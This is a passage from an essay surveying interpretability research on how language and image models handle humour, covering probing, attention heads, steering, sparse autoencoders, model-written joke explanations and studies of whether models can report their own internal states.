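The researchers first trained a classifier on top of BERT without changing BERT's own weights, a method called probing. The probe scored 53.6%, not reliably better than guessing. The same probe on RoBERTa scored 57.5%. When given both headlines, the BERT probe picked the satirical one 68.9% of the time. But choosing the headline to which GPT-2, another early model, gave the lower probability was right 70.4% of the time. So this probe gives no sign that BERT had any knowledge of satire beyond what surprisal offers.

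Then they trained all of BERT's weights on the task. Accuracy rose to 64.5% on single headlines and 76.6% on pairs. They also looked for what had changed in the single-headline version.

Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side, and it computes how much information each position should take from every other position. After training, head 6 in layer 10 put unusually high weight on the word that players had changed to remove the joke. In the BP headline that word is "spilling". The researchers checked this on headlines in which players had changed exactly one word, and compared it with simpler ways of guessing the word:

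| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random word | 8% |
| The word GPT-2 found most surprising | 10% |
| The last word of the most commonly edited type, such as nouns | 11% |
| The last word | 12% |
| The word with the most weight from head 6 | 37% |

BERT's training data did not mark which word was funny. In this version, the data contained only single headlines with a label, never the two headlines together. The head did not react to the same position in serious headlines. When a random word replaced the funny one, the head's response fell to 60% of its usual strength, so surprise explains only part of its response.

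Peyrard and colleagues named it the laughing head. It still pointed at the wrong word 63% of the time.

The researchers tested what BERT's decisions depended on by hiding the words of each headline one at a time. Hiding the funny word changed the classification from funny to serious 24% of the time, compared with 13% for any other word. This shows that the classification depends on the funny word, but not whether it depends on the attention head, because the researchers never switched the head off to see whether BERT performed worse.

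After the same training, RoBERTa scored 64.9% on single headlines but developed no laughing head. A network can evidently do this task just as well without one, so the head in BERT may be how it does the task or a side effect. Peyrard and colleagues knew of a 2019 warning by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace that attention patterns do not directly explain a model's decisions, and responded by comparing the trained BERT with the original. The comparison establishes that the pattern came from the training, but not that BERT's verdicts rely on it.

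Even if they do rely on the head, it only points at "spilling", and a person has to add that oil companies aren't supposed to plan their spills. BERT must have computed something about what is odd in the headline by layer 10 to find the right word, but the head's position doesn't show what it computed. The head also appeared only after training on thousands of headlines labelled as funny or serious, so it is weak evidence about models like Llama, which learned about jokes from ordinary text.

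### Right answers, wrong part of the picture

*HumorDB* (Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman, 2025) applies the same idea to pictures. In one picture, surgeons seem to have just removed a phone from a patient's hand, and 83% of viewers called it funny. With the phone edited out, 86% called it not funny. The collection has 1,271 such pairs, and the edited area of each picture shows roughly where the joke is.

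The researchers trained several image networks to label pictures as funny or not and looked inside four of them. They applied the classifier to the output of each layer, much as the logit lens does with words, to see at which layer the right answer emerged. They also combined the attention of all layers into one map for each picture and measured the map's recall, roughly the share of the funny area that it highlighted.

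| Network | Accuracy at the best layer | Recall of the funny area |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-G14 | about 70% | 0.27 |
| ViT-Huge | about 62% | 0.17 |
| DINOv2-Large | about 58% | 0.006 |
| ViT-Large | about 57% | 0.24 |

Accuracy in ViT-G14 rose through the layers and peaked near the end, while in DINOv2-Large it levelled off within the first fifth of the layers.

In the last two rows, DINOv2-Large put almost no attention on the funny area and ViT-Large covered about 40 times as much of it, yet they were equally good at the task. DINOv2-Large may have relied on the general look of funny pictures, or a map that blends all the layers may miss the place where the network takes in the phone. Jain and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and they did not change any activations to test either explanation.

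The networks might simply have learned to spot edited pictures, so the researchers tested them on 650 ordinary photographs from other collections. Five networks correctly classified these as unfunny between 62% and 81% of the time. The networks had therefore learned something besides signs of editing, though the weakest still classified more than a third of the photographs as funny.

### Comparing people with models

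Another approach is to test whether a model organises funny sentences as people do, without searching for a humour component. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) gave 211 students and several models 240 short sentences. Some were funny, and others were sarcastic, idiomatic, emotional, ordinary or in Gen Z slang. Each sentence came with 40 questions to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning.

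Each sentence thus becomes a list of 40 ratings, and the distance between sentences $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{40}(r_{iq}-r_{jq})^2}$$

where $r_{iq}$ is the rating of sentence $i$ on question $q$. The researchers calculated all the distances once from people's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two sets. A high correlation means that sentences which are close together for people are also close together for the model.

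GPT-4's overall correlation was 0.64, lower than the 0.76 found by directly comparing average ratings. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers may come from different underlying representations. Among three of Google's Gemma models, the largest agreed with people more than the middle one did on sarcasm (0.71 against 0.59) and slang (0.69 against 0.43). The largest model's agreement with people on the funny sentences was still fairly weak, and the researchers found no consistent improvement with size.

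These "representations" consist entirely of ratings, so the study doesn't look inside any network. Part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.64 may be noise, since the higher figure comes from comparing averages over whole categories and the lower one depends on single sentences. The benchmark is also a little unreliable, because the correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.95 to 1.00 in one analysis and 0.75 to 0.85 in another.

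The method would work just as well on activations. Researchers could calculate the distances between a model's activations for 40 puns and check whether puns that people find alike are also close together inside the model. This would be better than decoding a yes or no for each joke, but it still wouldn't show that the model uses these distances.

### Where in the sentence to look

A model produces one activation vector per token in each layer, so anyone looking for a concept in a sentence has to choose which vector to use. Bau used the one at the full stop. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think this is a poor choice.

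Researchers measured each token's reading on a concept's direction, $s=x\cdot v$, for many concepts in pictures and text. The readings were noisy. In one collection of photographs, at the best layers, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept had higher readings than 98% of the patches that didn't. The reliable evidence came from a few tokens with extreme readings, and the researchers usually detected a concept best by counting only the top 5% to 10% of its readings. The table shows F1 scores for a version of Llama 3.2 that handles both pictures and text.

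| Texts | Last token | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, by type of argument | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Software reviews, by topic | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Comments, by emotion | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

(For the last-token method, Goldberg and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.)

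They also have an explanation for this. Suppose that an attention head both reads a concept's direction and writes back to it. It then changes the reading of token $i$ to

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_is_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_is_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of the writing and the reading. Tokens with high readings take most of their information from other tokens with high readings, so they gain the most. Take eleven tokens, nine of which read 0, one 1 and one 2, and set both strengths to 1. After one such layer the readings are 0.27, 1.92 and 3.64. Both gaps have grown, the upper one slightly more, and several layers of this leave a few tokens far above the rest.

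When the researchers switched off heads of this type, the gap between the extreme tokens and the others shrank more than when they switched off random heads. This causal intervention shows which heads build up the signal, but the change was in the readings, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers depend on that signal.

Of the concepts tested, sarcasm is the closest to humour. Two posts about waking up illustrate it. In the sarcastic one, the writer says there is no better way to wake up than having a dog jump on your stomach while another leaves a dead rodent on the bed. In the plain one, the writer says the alarm is too loud. These posts differ in much more than sarcasm, so a direction that separated them might represent dogs rather than sarcasm. Changing "no better way" to "no worse way" would remove the sarcasm and keep the dogs, and a few hundred pairs like that would make a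 much stricter test.

For puns, the obvious candidate for an extreme token is the one with the double meaning. If so, Bau's full stop may hold only a weak copy of the signal, and reading the activations at "suit" might work better. But the student's objection is also strongest there, because the vector at "suit" contains a lot of information about the word itself.

### Pushing the model towards a joke

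The methods so far only read activations. Steering changes them, by adding a direction while the model runs:

$$x'=x+\alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added direction. If adding a joke direction makes the model produce more jokes, the direction has some influence on its behaviour.

At the last layer, a word's score is $u_w\cdot x$, so steering multiplies the ratio of "suit" to "lawyer" by

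$$e^{\alpha(u_{\text{suit}}-u_{\text{lawyer}})\cdot d}$$

If "lawyer" starts with a probability of 0.6 and "suit" with 0.01, the multiplier has to exceed 60. (This leaves out a rescaling step before the scoring, which changes the numbers but not the argument.)

The multiplier doesn't depend on the sentence, so a direction strong enough to finish the tailor's sentence with "suit" would also make "suit" more likely in the joke about the arrested iPhone, which needs "battery". No single direction at the last layer can make the model end each sentence on the pun that fits it. Researchers would have to add a direction at an earlier layer and rely on the remaining layers to produce the right word.

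This might not work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied questions with one-word answers on several models, mainly Google's 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. One task was to continue a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". At layer 5, a nonlinear probe recovered the right answer 91% of the time, but the logit lens recovered it 0% of the time until layer 18. Steering towards a chosen answer had almost no effect at layer 13 and worked well at layer 24.

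So a probe can decode information at a layer where simple steering has no effect. The probe may have computed part of the answer itself, since a classifier that detects "Wednesday" in the activations can learn to output "Thursday". Or the answer may already be there in a form that later layers can use but that adding a single direction can't change. In that case, a failure to steer the model doesn't show that it isn't using the information.

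Billa found that the logit lens predicts fairly well which types of question steering will work on. Over 24 types, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model, with the largest effect of steering. In an 8-billion-weight Llama, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 0.77. For questions about odd and even numbers, the effect was typically below 0.01.

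Billa's results partly defend steering, because they suggest that some of its failures come from choosing the wrong layer, not from looking for a concept the model lacks. Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default, and this does work for some behaviours. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and Billa's demonstration showed that refusal was easy to separate at the middle layer of a small Llama model. But a refusal can use much the same words every time, while each pun needs a different word. A pun direction must be added early enough for later layers to select that word and late enough to have any effect, and nobody knows in advance whether such a layer exists.

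Bau's second experiment offers a way to find out. The unfinished tailor sentence can follow two puns or two plain sentences. Its words are the same in both cases, so any difference in the activations at "excellent" can't come from the ending. The average difference over many jokes gives a direction for something like *expect a pun*. A researcher could add this direction to the activations for unfinished jokes with no puns before them, one layer at a time, and check whether "suit" becomes more likely for the tailor and "battery" for the iPhone.

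Success would show that the direction can produce puns, but not that the model normally relies on it. For that, a researcher has to take the direction away:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1. If the model relies on this direction, removing it should stop the model from writing puns, even after two other puns. Overlap causes problems here too. In the two-number network, removing the joke direction from the complaint turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0, 0.8)$, so the complaint loses some of its informality even though it contained no joke. A model that writes fewer puns after this operation might therefore only have become more formal. The researcher would need to check its tone and its handling of ordinary ambiguous words before concluding that the operation had removed humour.

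### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In a common version, it computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i d_i+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned in training along with the directions. Training makes this total as small as possible:

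$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\mu\sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using a lot of features.

If the autoencoder has learned the directions for joke, informal tone and question, it can rebuild the train complaint's vector, $(0.6, 0.8)$, exactly from either 1 unit of informal tone or 0.6 units of joke plus 0.8 units of question. The feature strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first. The joke feature therefore correctly stays at zero.

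People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts that should have activated it but didn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this by collecting 15 texts that activate a feature, having a language model write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new texts also activated it.

They did this for an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor texts don't explain these failures, because human judges who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of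 other real examples.

One cause is feature absorption. When an autoencoder has a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra, the sparsity penalty encourages it to use only the narrower one on algebra. Similarly, a joke feature could fail to activate on puns if the autoencoder also has a pun feature. Someone who switched off the joke feature and found that the model still made puns might wrongly conclude that the model handles puns separately from other humour.

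The same data also include evidence in favour of these features. About 94% of the interpretable features responded to more than half of the new texts, and most features of any kind scored well. Some features with poor interpretability ratings made good sense when the researchers examined them, so automatic ratings can also be too harsh. However, these results cover only a selected group, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly four in five of the features they sampled, which were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that larger autoencoders have less reliable features on average. This is a problem for humour, because finding separate features for puns, sarcasm and satire will probably require a large autoencoder.

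Billa suggests that sparse autoencoders may help where difference-of-means steering fails, and cites a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A joke feature that worked as well would be good evidence that strengthening it can change what a model writes. But it might not help people understand humour, since nobody learned anything new about the bridge from the bridge feature.

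### From a component to a rule

None of these experiments produced a rule, which fits the third claim, but they are weaker evidence that present tools can't produce one. The best example of a humour component is in a network far smaller than today's models, and Peyrard and colleagues didn't switch it off. Bau's first look inside Llama was a classroom demonstration. An optimist can fairly say that researchers have barely tried, and that the small network for modular addition also looked opaque until somebody worked out how it did the addition.

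Researchers might find a feature in a large Llama model that is active on puns. If switching it off turned "suit" back into "lawyer" after two puns, and left the model's tone and its grasp of ordinary ambiguity intact, they would have shown that the model uses the feature. None of these studies has shown this for humour in a large language model. Even with that result, researchers would describe the model as treating a sentence as a pun when the pun feature is active, which is true but circular.

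To get a rule, they would have to say what activates the feature without mentioning the feature. They could trace its inputs back through earlier layers and might find that it responds when a word has two meanings and the sentence supports both. People could check this rule because it predicts a strong response to "suit" and "brief" in the tailor sentence, none to "needle" or "spoon", and none to the fairy-tale joke once "tick" has replaced "dragon". Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted most ruined puns of that kind. If Llama's feature responded to them too, this rule would be false, and the true one would have to include whatever else activates the feature.

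The tracing could also lead to a large collection of specific associations. The network has to compute whether a sentence supports both meanings, and it may do so with one piece of knowledge that connects tailors with suits, another that connects courts with suits, and many thousands more for other puns. Researchers would then understand each step they looked at but still have no general rule to report.

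## Whether a model's own explanations reveal what it uses

Asking a model why a joke is funny is quicker than tracing a feature back through the layers of its network, but the fourth of the six claims is that models do not reliably describe in their own words what they have learned. If asked about the tailor joke, most chatbots will probably answer that a suit can be a garment or a court case. That explains the joke well, but it may not explain how the model itself handles the joke.

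An explanation is *correct* if it is true of the joke, *persuasive* if readers accept it, and *faithful* if it describes what produced the model's judgement. It can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 picks the third card in a list far too often. Suppose it picks a pun in third place and then praises the wordplay. The wordplay is real and the explanation would convince most readers, but the model may have picked the card because of its position. If a model instead answered "this sentence is laid out like a lot of jokes", it might be describing its processing accurately, but readers would learn nothing about the joke.

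### Explaining 600 jokes

Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, tested whether models' explanations are correct. They collected 150 jokes of each of four types:

- *homographic puns*, which use two meanings of one spelling, such as "croaked" for speaking hoarsely and for dying
- *heterographic puns*, which use two words that sound alike, such as "lint" and "leant"
- *non-topical jokes* from Reddit, which need only common sense, such as one that compares an absent father to a boomerang
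- *topical jokes* from Reddit, which depend on particular people or events

Eight models explained every joke in about 100 words. They were the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama. One of the researchers scored all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. Mistakes lowered the accuracy score, and omissions lowered the completeness score. For example, "It's a pun on 'suit'" would get 5 for accuracy and perhaps 2 for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

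GPT-4o did best, but no model was reliable on all four types of joke. Nearly all the models did best on homographic puns. They made more false statements about heterographic puns, probably because they learn from spelling, which gives only indirect information about sound. Topical jokes had the lowest success rate. The models generally lost more marks for leaving things out than for making things up.

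The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a good explanation. The coefficient for the larger version of a model was 1.707, meaning that its odds were $e^{1.707}\approx5.5$ times those of the smaller version. The odds were 1.8 times as high for homographic puns, 0.60 times as high for non-topical jokes and 0.56 times as high for topical ones, presumably all compared with heterographic puns. By these figures, topical jokes were only slightly harder than other jokes from Reddit, and the difference between Reddit jokes and puns was larger, although Loakman and colleagues emphasise how hard the topical jokes were.

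Models do fail in a distinctive way on topical jokes. In one joke, the makers of Tide, a laundry detergent, can afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of a new market in teenage snacks. This refers to the Tide Pod Challenge of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat capsules of detergent. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all mentioned the challenge, but none of the smaller versions did. GPT-4o Mini explained that sales had gone up because teenagers are messy eaters.

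Someone who had never heard of the challenge might well accept this. The study can't show how often that happens, because its scorers worked from a rubric and knew what the jokes meant. To measure it, researchers would have to show correct and incorrect explanations to people who don't get the joke and count how many of each they believe. I expect topical jokes to give the worst results on this test too, because readers would lack the fact they need to catch the mistake.

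Scoring explanations is also a matter of judgement. Two students rescored 320 of them and agreed with the main scorer 80.5% of the time on whether an explanation was good, so small differences between models mean little. All eight models are also old, and current ones may do much better.

### What a perfect score would leave out

A model could get full marks on all 600 jokes by repeating what people write about jokes. Loakman and colleagues think the models' training data probably included most of these jokes but few explanations of them, and a check of some of the jokes found few explanations. But a model doesn't need an existing explanation of the "suit" joke to explain it. Dictionaries give both meanings of "suit", and many web pages explain other puns of the same form. A model could combine these into a correct explanation of the joke even if it would rate the joke 2 out of 10.

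When someone asks a model for a rating and then for the reason, the model computes the explanation as new text, continuing a conversation that already contains the rating. Attention can reach activations from earlier positions, so information about how the rating came about may still be available. But ordinary training doesn't force the model to use that information, and a standard explanation of puns would please the reader just as much.

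A simple way to look for this problem would be to change the rating. If a model rated a joke 8, a researcher could edit the conversation to show a 2 and then ask for the reason. If the model justified the 2 as fluently as it would have justified the 8, its explanation would depend more on the edited rating than on whatever produced the original one.

### Changing one word

A better test uses the explanation to predict how the model will rate an altered joke. Suppose a model rates the tailor joke 7 out of 10, and its explanation is that "suit" has a double meaning. If that is what produced the rating, replacing "suit" with "attorney" should lower it, since "attorney" fits the courtroom but has no second meaning related to tailoring. The researcher writes down this prediction, then asks for a rating of the new sentence in a fresh conversation. In the same conversation, the model might lower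 its rating only to match its earlier explanation.

If the rating stays at 7, the explanation was wrong about the model. If it drops to 2, the explanation has passed, but only an easy test. "Attorney" is also much less surprising than "suit", so a model that simply rewards surprise would lower its rating as well. So would a model that likes any mention of clothes in a joke about a tailor. Other endings separate these possibilities:

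| Ending | Rating if double meaning matters | Rating if surprise matters | Rating if clothes matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| suit | high | high | high |
| attorney | low | low | low |
| jacket | low | high | high |
| spoon | low | high | low |

One joke proves little, because ratings are noisy and a new word changes more than one thing. Over many jokes, the explanations should help people predict the model's ratings. One group of people could see each joke, the edited version and the explanation, and a second group could see everything except the explanation. Both would guess whether the rating falls, stays the same or rises. The value of the explanations is then

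$$G=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct guesses in each group.

The second group is essential because people already know, without the explanations, that "attorney" ruins the joke. Suppose there are 200 jokes with five edits each, and the groups are right 80% and 78% of the time. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of at least 1.8, so the explanations may have added nothing, which would count as a failure. It would also be a failure if the ratings changed just as much after edits that should be irrelevant according to the explanations, such as moving the joke from first to third place in a list.

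Models still accepted some of the ruined puns. This is a bad sign, because a verdict that stays the same when the double meaning is removed can't have depended entirely on that meaning. But Zangari and Marcuzzo did not use each model's explanation of the intact pun to predict its verdict on the ruined one, so we can't determine $G$ from their results.

### Can a model report on itself?

Researchers have also studied more generally whether models can report on their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for calling such a report introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own representations, in the way that "I was guessing" describes how an answer came about.

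Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model sees sentences with labels that researchers derived from its own activations, and must label new ones. Each sentence described an acceptable or unethical action. Llama 3.1 8B did well, but the labels largely matched the ethics of the sentences, so the model could have succeeded just by reading the sentences. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before deriving the internal ones, the internal labels no longer matched the sentences' meaning, and accuracy fell to about what the model would get by always choosing the more common label.

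In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured the strength of each belief inside the network, sorted the strengths into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier whose only input was the starting vectors for "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them.

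| Model | Belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier without access to the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | learned | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | from the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | learned | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | from the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well every time, so the models' success is no evidence of privileged access.

In the third experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added a direction representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. It sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Singh and colleagues also tested prompts that said the model was obsessed with the concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could tell injections from normal trials, often classified these prompts as injections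 too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

These models may therefore detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They also describe more encouraging work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations. The models then reported those weights accurately. The reports might draw on stored facts about the model's habits rather than on observing a decision as it happens, but stored facts would be enough for extracting knowledge of humour.

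Plunkett's design would work well for jokes. Researchers could train a model to rate jokes by a secret formula that gives set weights to wordplay and brevity and deducts points for animals, then ask it what affects its ratings. They would know the right answer, which they never do with an ordinary model. In a harsher test, they would steer a model until it rated a dull sentence such as "The train leaves at nine" as hilarious, and then ask it why. If its answer cited a double meaning, that would be good evidence that it makes up explanations when asked.

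### What a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the reportable ones in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated how a small change to an activation changes the final layer, at the same position or a later one, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

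$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives each word $w$ the score $u_w\cdot(J_\ell h_\ell)$. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. (If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.)

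When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the activation patterns for many concepts into the part that the lens can express, which they call the J-space component, and the rest. Swapping the J-space component, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

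This is partly true by construction, because the researchers built the lens to find directions that make the model produce particular words. Their results on reasoning are more surprising. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs the concept of a spider but never writes the word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping J-space components changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the rest did so 28% of the time. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

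So a model's reports can reflect concepts that it actually uses. But the same study shows that models also use a lot of knowledge by other routes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In a similar test, changing the model's internal count of the characters in a line changed the number it reported from 46 to 65, but did not change where it broke the next line.

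Nobody knows which of these cases is more like judging a joke. A model might end the tailor's sentence with "suit" the way it continues a Spanish passage, and use the concept of a pun only when someone asks about it. Its explanation would be sincere, in a sense, but would leave out what produced the ending. Researchers could test this by giving a model two puns and the unfinished tailor joke, and replacing "pun" with "proverb" in the J-space. If the model described the sentences as proverbs but still wrote "suit", the concept it reported didn't produce the ending.

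Other results suggest that the answer may depend on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions throughout the middle layers, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment about as well as before, but its scores on analogies and sonnets fell below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Removing these directions might similarly leave a model able to recognise a joke but not to write one.

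The lens also has limits that matter for humour in particular. It reads out single tokens, so it has no entry for "double meaning", and it lists words without the relations between them. A readout of "tailor", "court" and "clothes" would fit the joke and a plain story about a tailor on trial equally well. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces published code and a demonstration on open models, so anyone can now try the lens on jokes.

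### Translating activations into sentences

Describing a relation takes a sentence, and some researchers train a second model to write such sentences. They trained early versions on questions about activations whose answers they already knew from the text. This method works only when the answers are known, and nobody knows them for what a network has learned about humour.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one. A describer, which is a copy of the model under study, takes an activation $x$ and writes a few short passages of English. A reconstructor, made from the model's earlier layers, receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained,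 which is the $R^2$ of De Ponte's test applied to activations. Always producing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Initial training on summaries of the preceding text brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of their examples is close to humour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and the model completed it with a line about a starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second, the describer's output already included a rabbit and a "recognizable joke template" with a reveal at the end. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time,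 the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house".

The same description mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and somebody painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their describers invent details, though these usually fit the general theme. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, and they found that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

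### A plausible story

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text is true.

If a network had one activation for puns and another for clichés, a describer could write "cliché" for every pun and "pun" for every cliché and still get a perfect reconstruction score, as long as the reconstructor had learned the same code. This exact swap is unlikely in practice, because the describer and reconstructor both start as copies of a model that already connects the word "pun" with puns, and a penalty keeps the describer's wording close to that model's. But this means the accuracy of the descriptions depends mostly on the starting model, and the reconstruction score does little to ensure it.

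The mouse experiment partly answers this objection, since changing the text changed what the model wrote. But Šekrst and Geld argue, about a similar experiment on rewards, that such an edit may just carry its own content into the network, much as an instruction in the prompt would. If so, the couplet shows that adding a mouse changes the rhymes, but not whether "joke template" describes anything the model was using.

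In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make describers more truthful. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they gave the describer activations from many layers and earlier positions. For a short final phase of training, another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when the researchers used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method also can't check the claims that matter most here, such as whether the model was treating a sentence as a joke, because they can't be verified by reading the text, as a claim that it mentions a tailor can.

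Bazzani and Mossing's results on causes are discouraging. In one test, Qwen was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge read the description of its activation and decided whether the mark had caused the error. This is similar to testing whether a model picked a joke because of its position in a list. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several ways of reading activations, including these describers, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is almost the same as the substitution test, and the result corresponds to $G\approx0$.

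With longer training, descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and about the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A describer can raise its score by repeating the original text, which for the tailor joke would mean repeating the joke.

### The best case for humour

This evidence supports the fourth claim, that models' descriptions aren't reliable. But one of Bazzani and Mossing's results suggests that the descriptions sometimes contain something new. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Apparently it had encoded these facts, which help to predict the next word, but couldn't state them when asked.

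How funny a joke is could be a fact of the same kind. People reply differently to good and bad jokes, so encoding how well a joke will be received would help a model predict web pages, whether or not it learns to put this into words. This would also fit with how badly some models do when asked directly which of two jokes is better.

The experiment is fairly easy to set up. Researchers could take pairs of captions with public votes and ask a model which caption people preferred, once showing it the captions and once showing it only descriptions of its activations as it read them. If the model answered better from the descriptions, they would contain something about humour that it doesn't state. The researchers could then edit a description, for example by removing a remark about a double meaning, and check whether the model's rating changed as predicted. An existing describer might also work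 for a model given some extra training on jokes, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describers lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly retrained versions of the same model.

The advantage in the original result may shrink as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 judged all three attributes much better from the text alone than Qwen did. Humour could be an exception if even strong models can't put much of what they know about it into words, but nobody has checked.

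If the experiment worked, it would produce a description for each joke. One might be that "suit" can mean either clothing or a legal case, and another that an amoeba wouldn't be expected to take up two seats. Someone would still have to work out what thousands of these descriptions have in common.

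## Whether humour has a short description

Thousands of notes about why individual jokes work would each be readable, but they wouldn't add up to a rule. The fifth of the six claims is that there may be no short rule behind them. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can understand a description only if it is short.
2. Judging humour takes a vast stock of facts, word meanings and social norms.
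3. So a short description has to leave out most of what a model uses when it judges a joke.

If this is right, better tools for looking inside networks won't help much, because there is no short rule for them to find.

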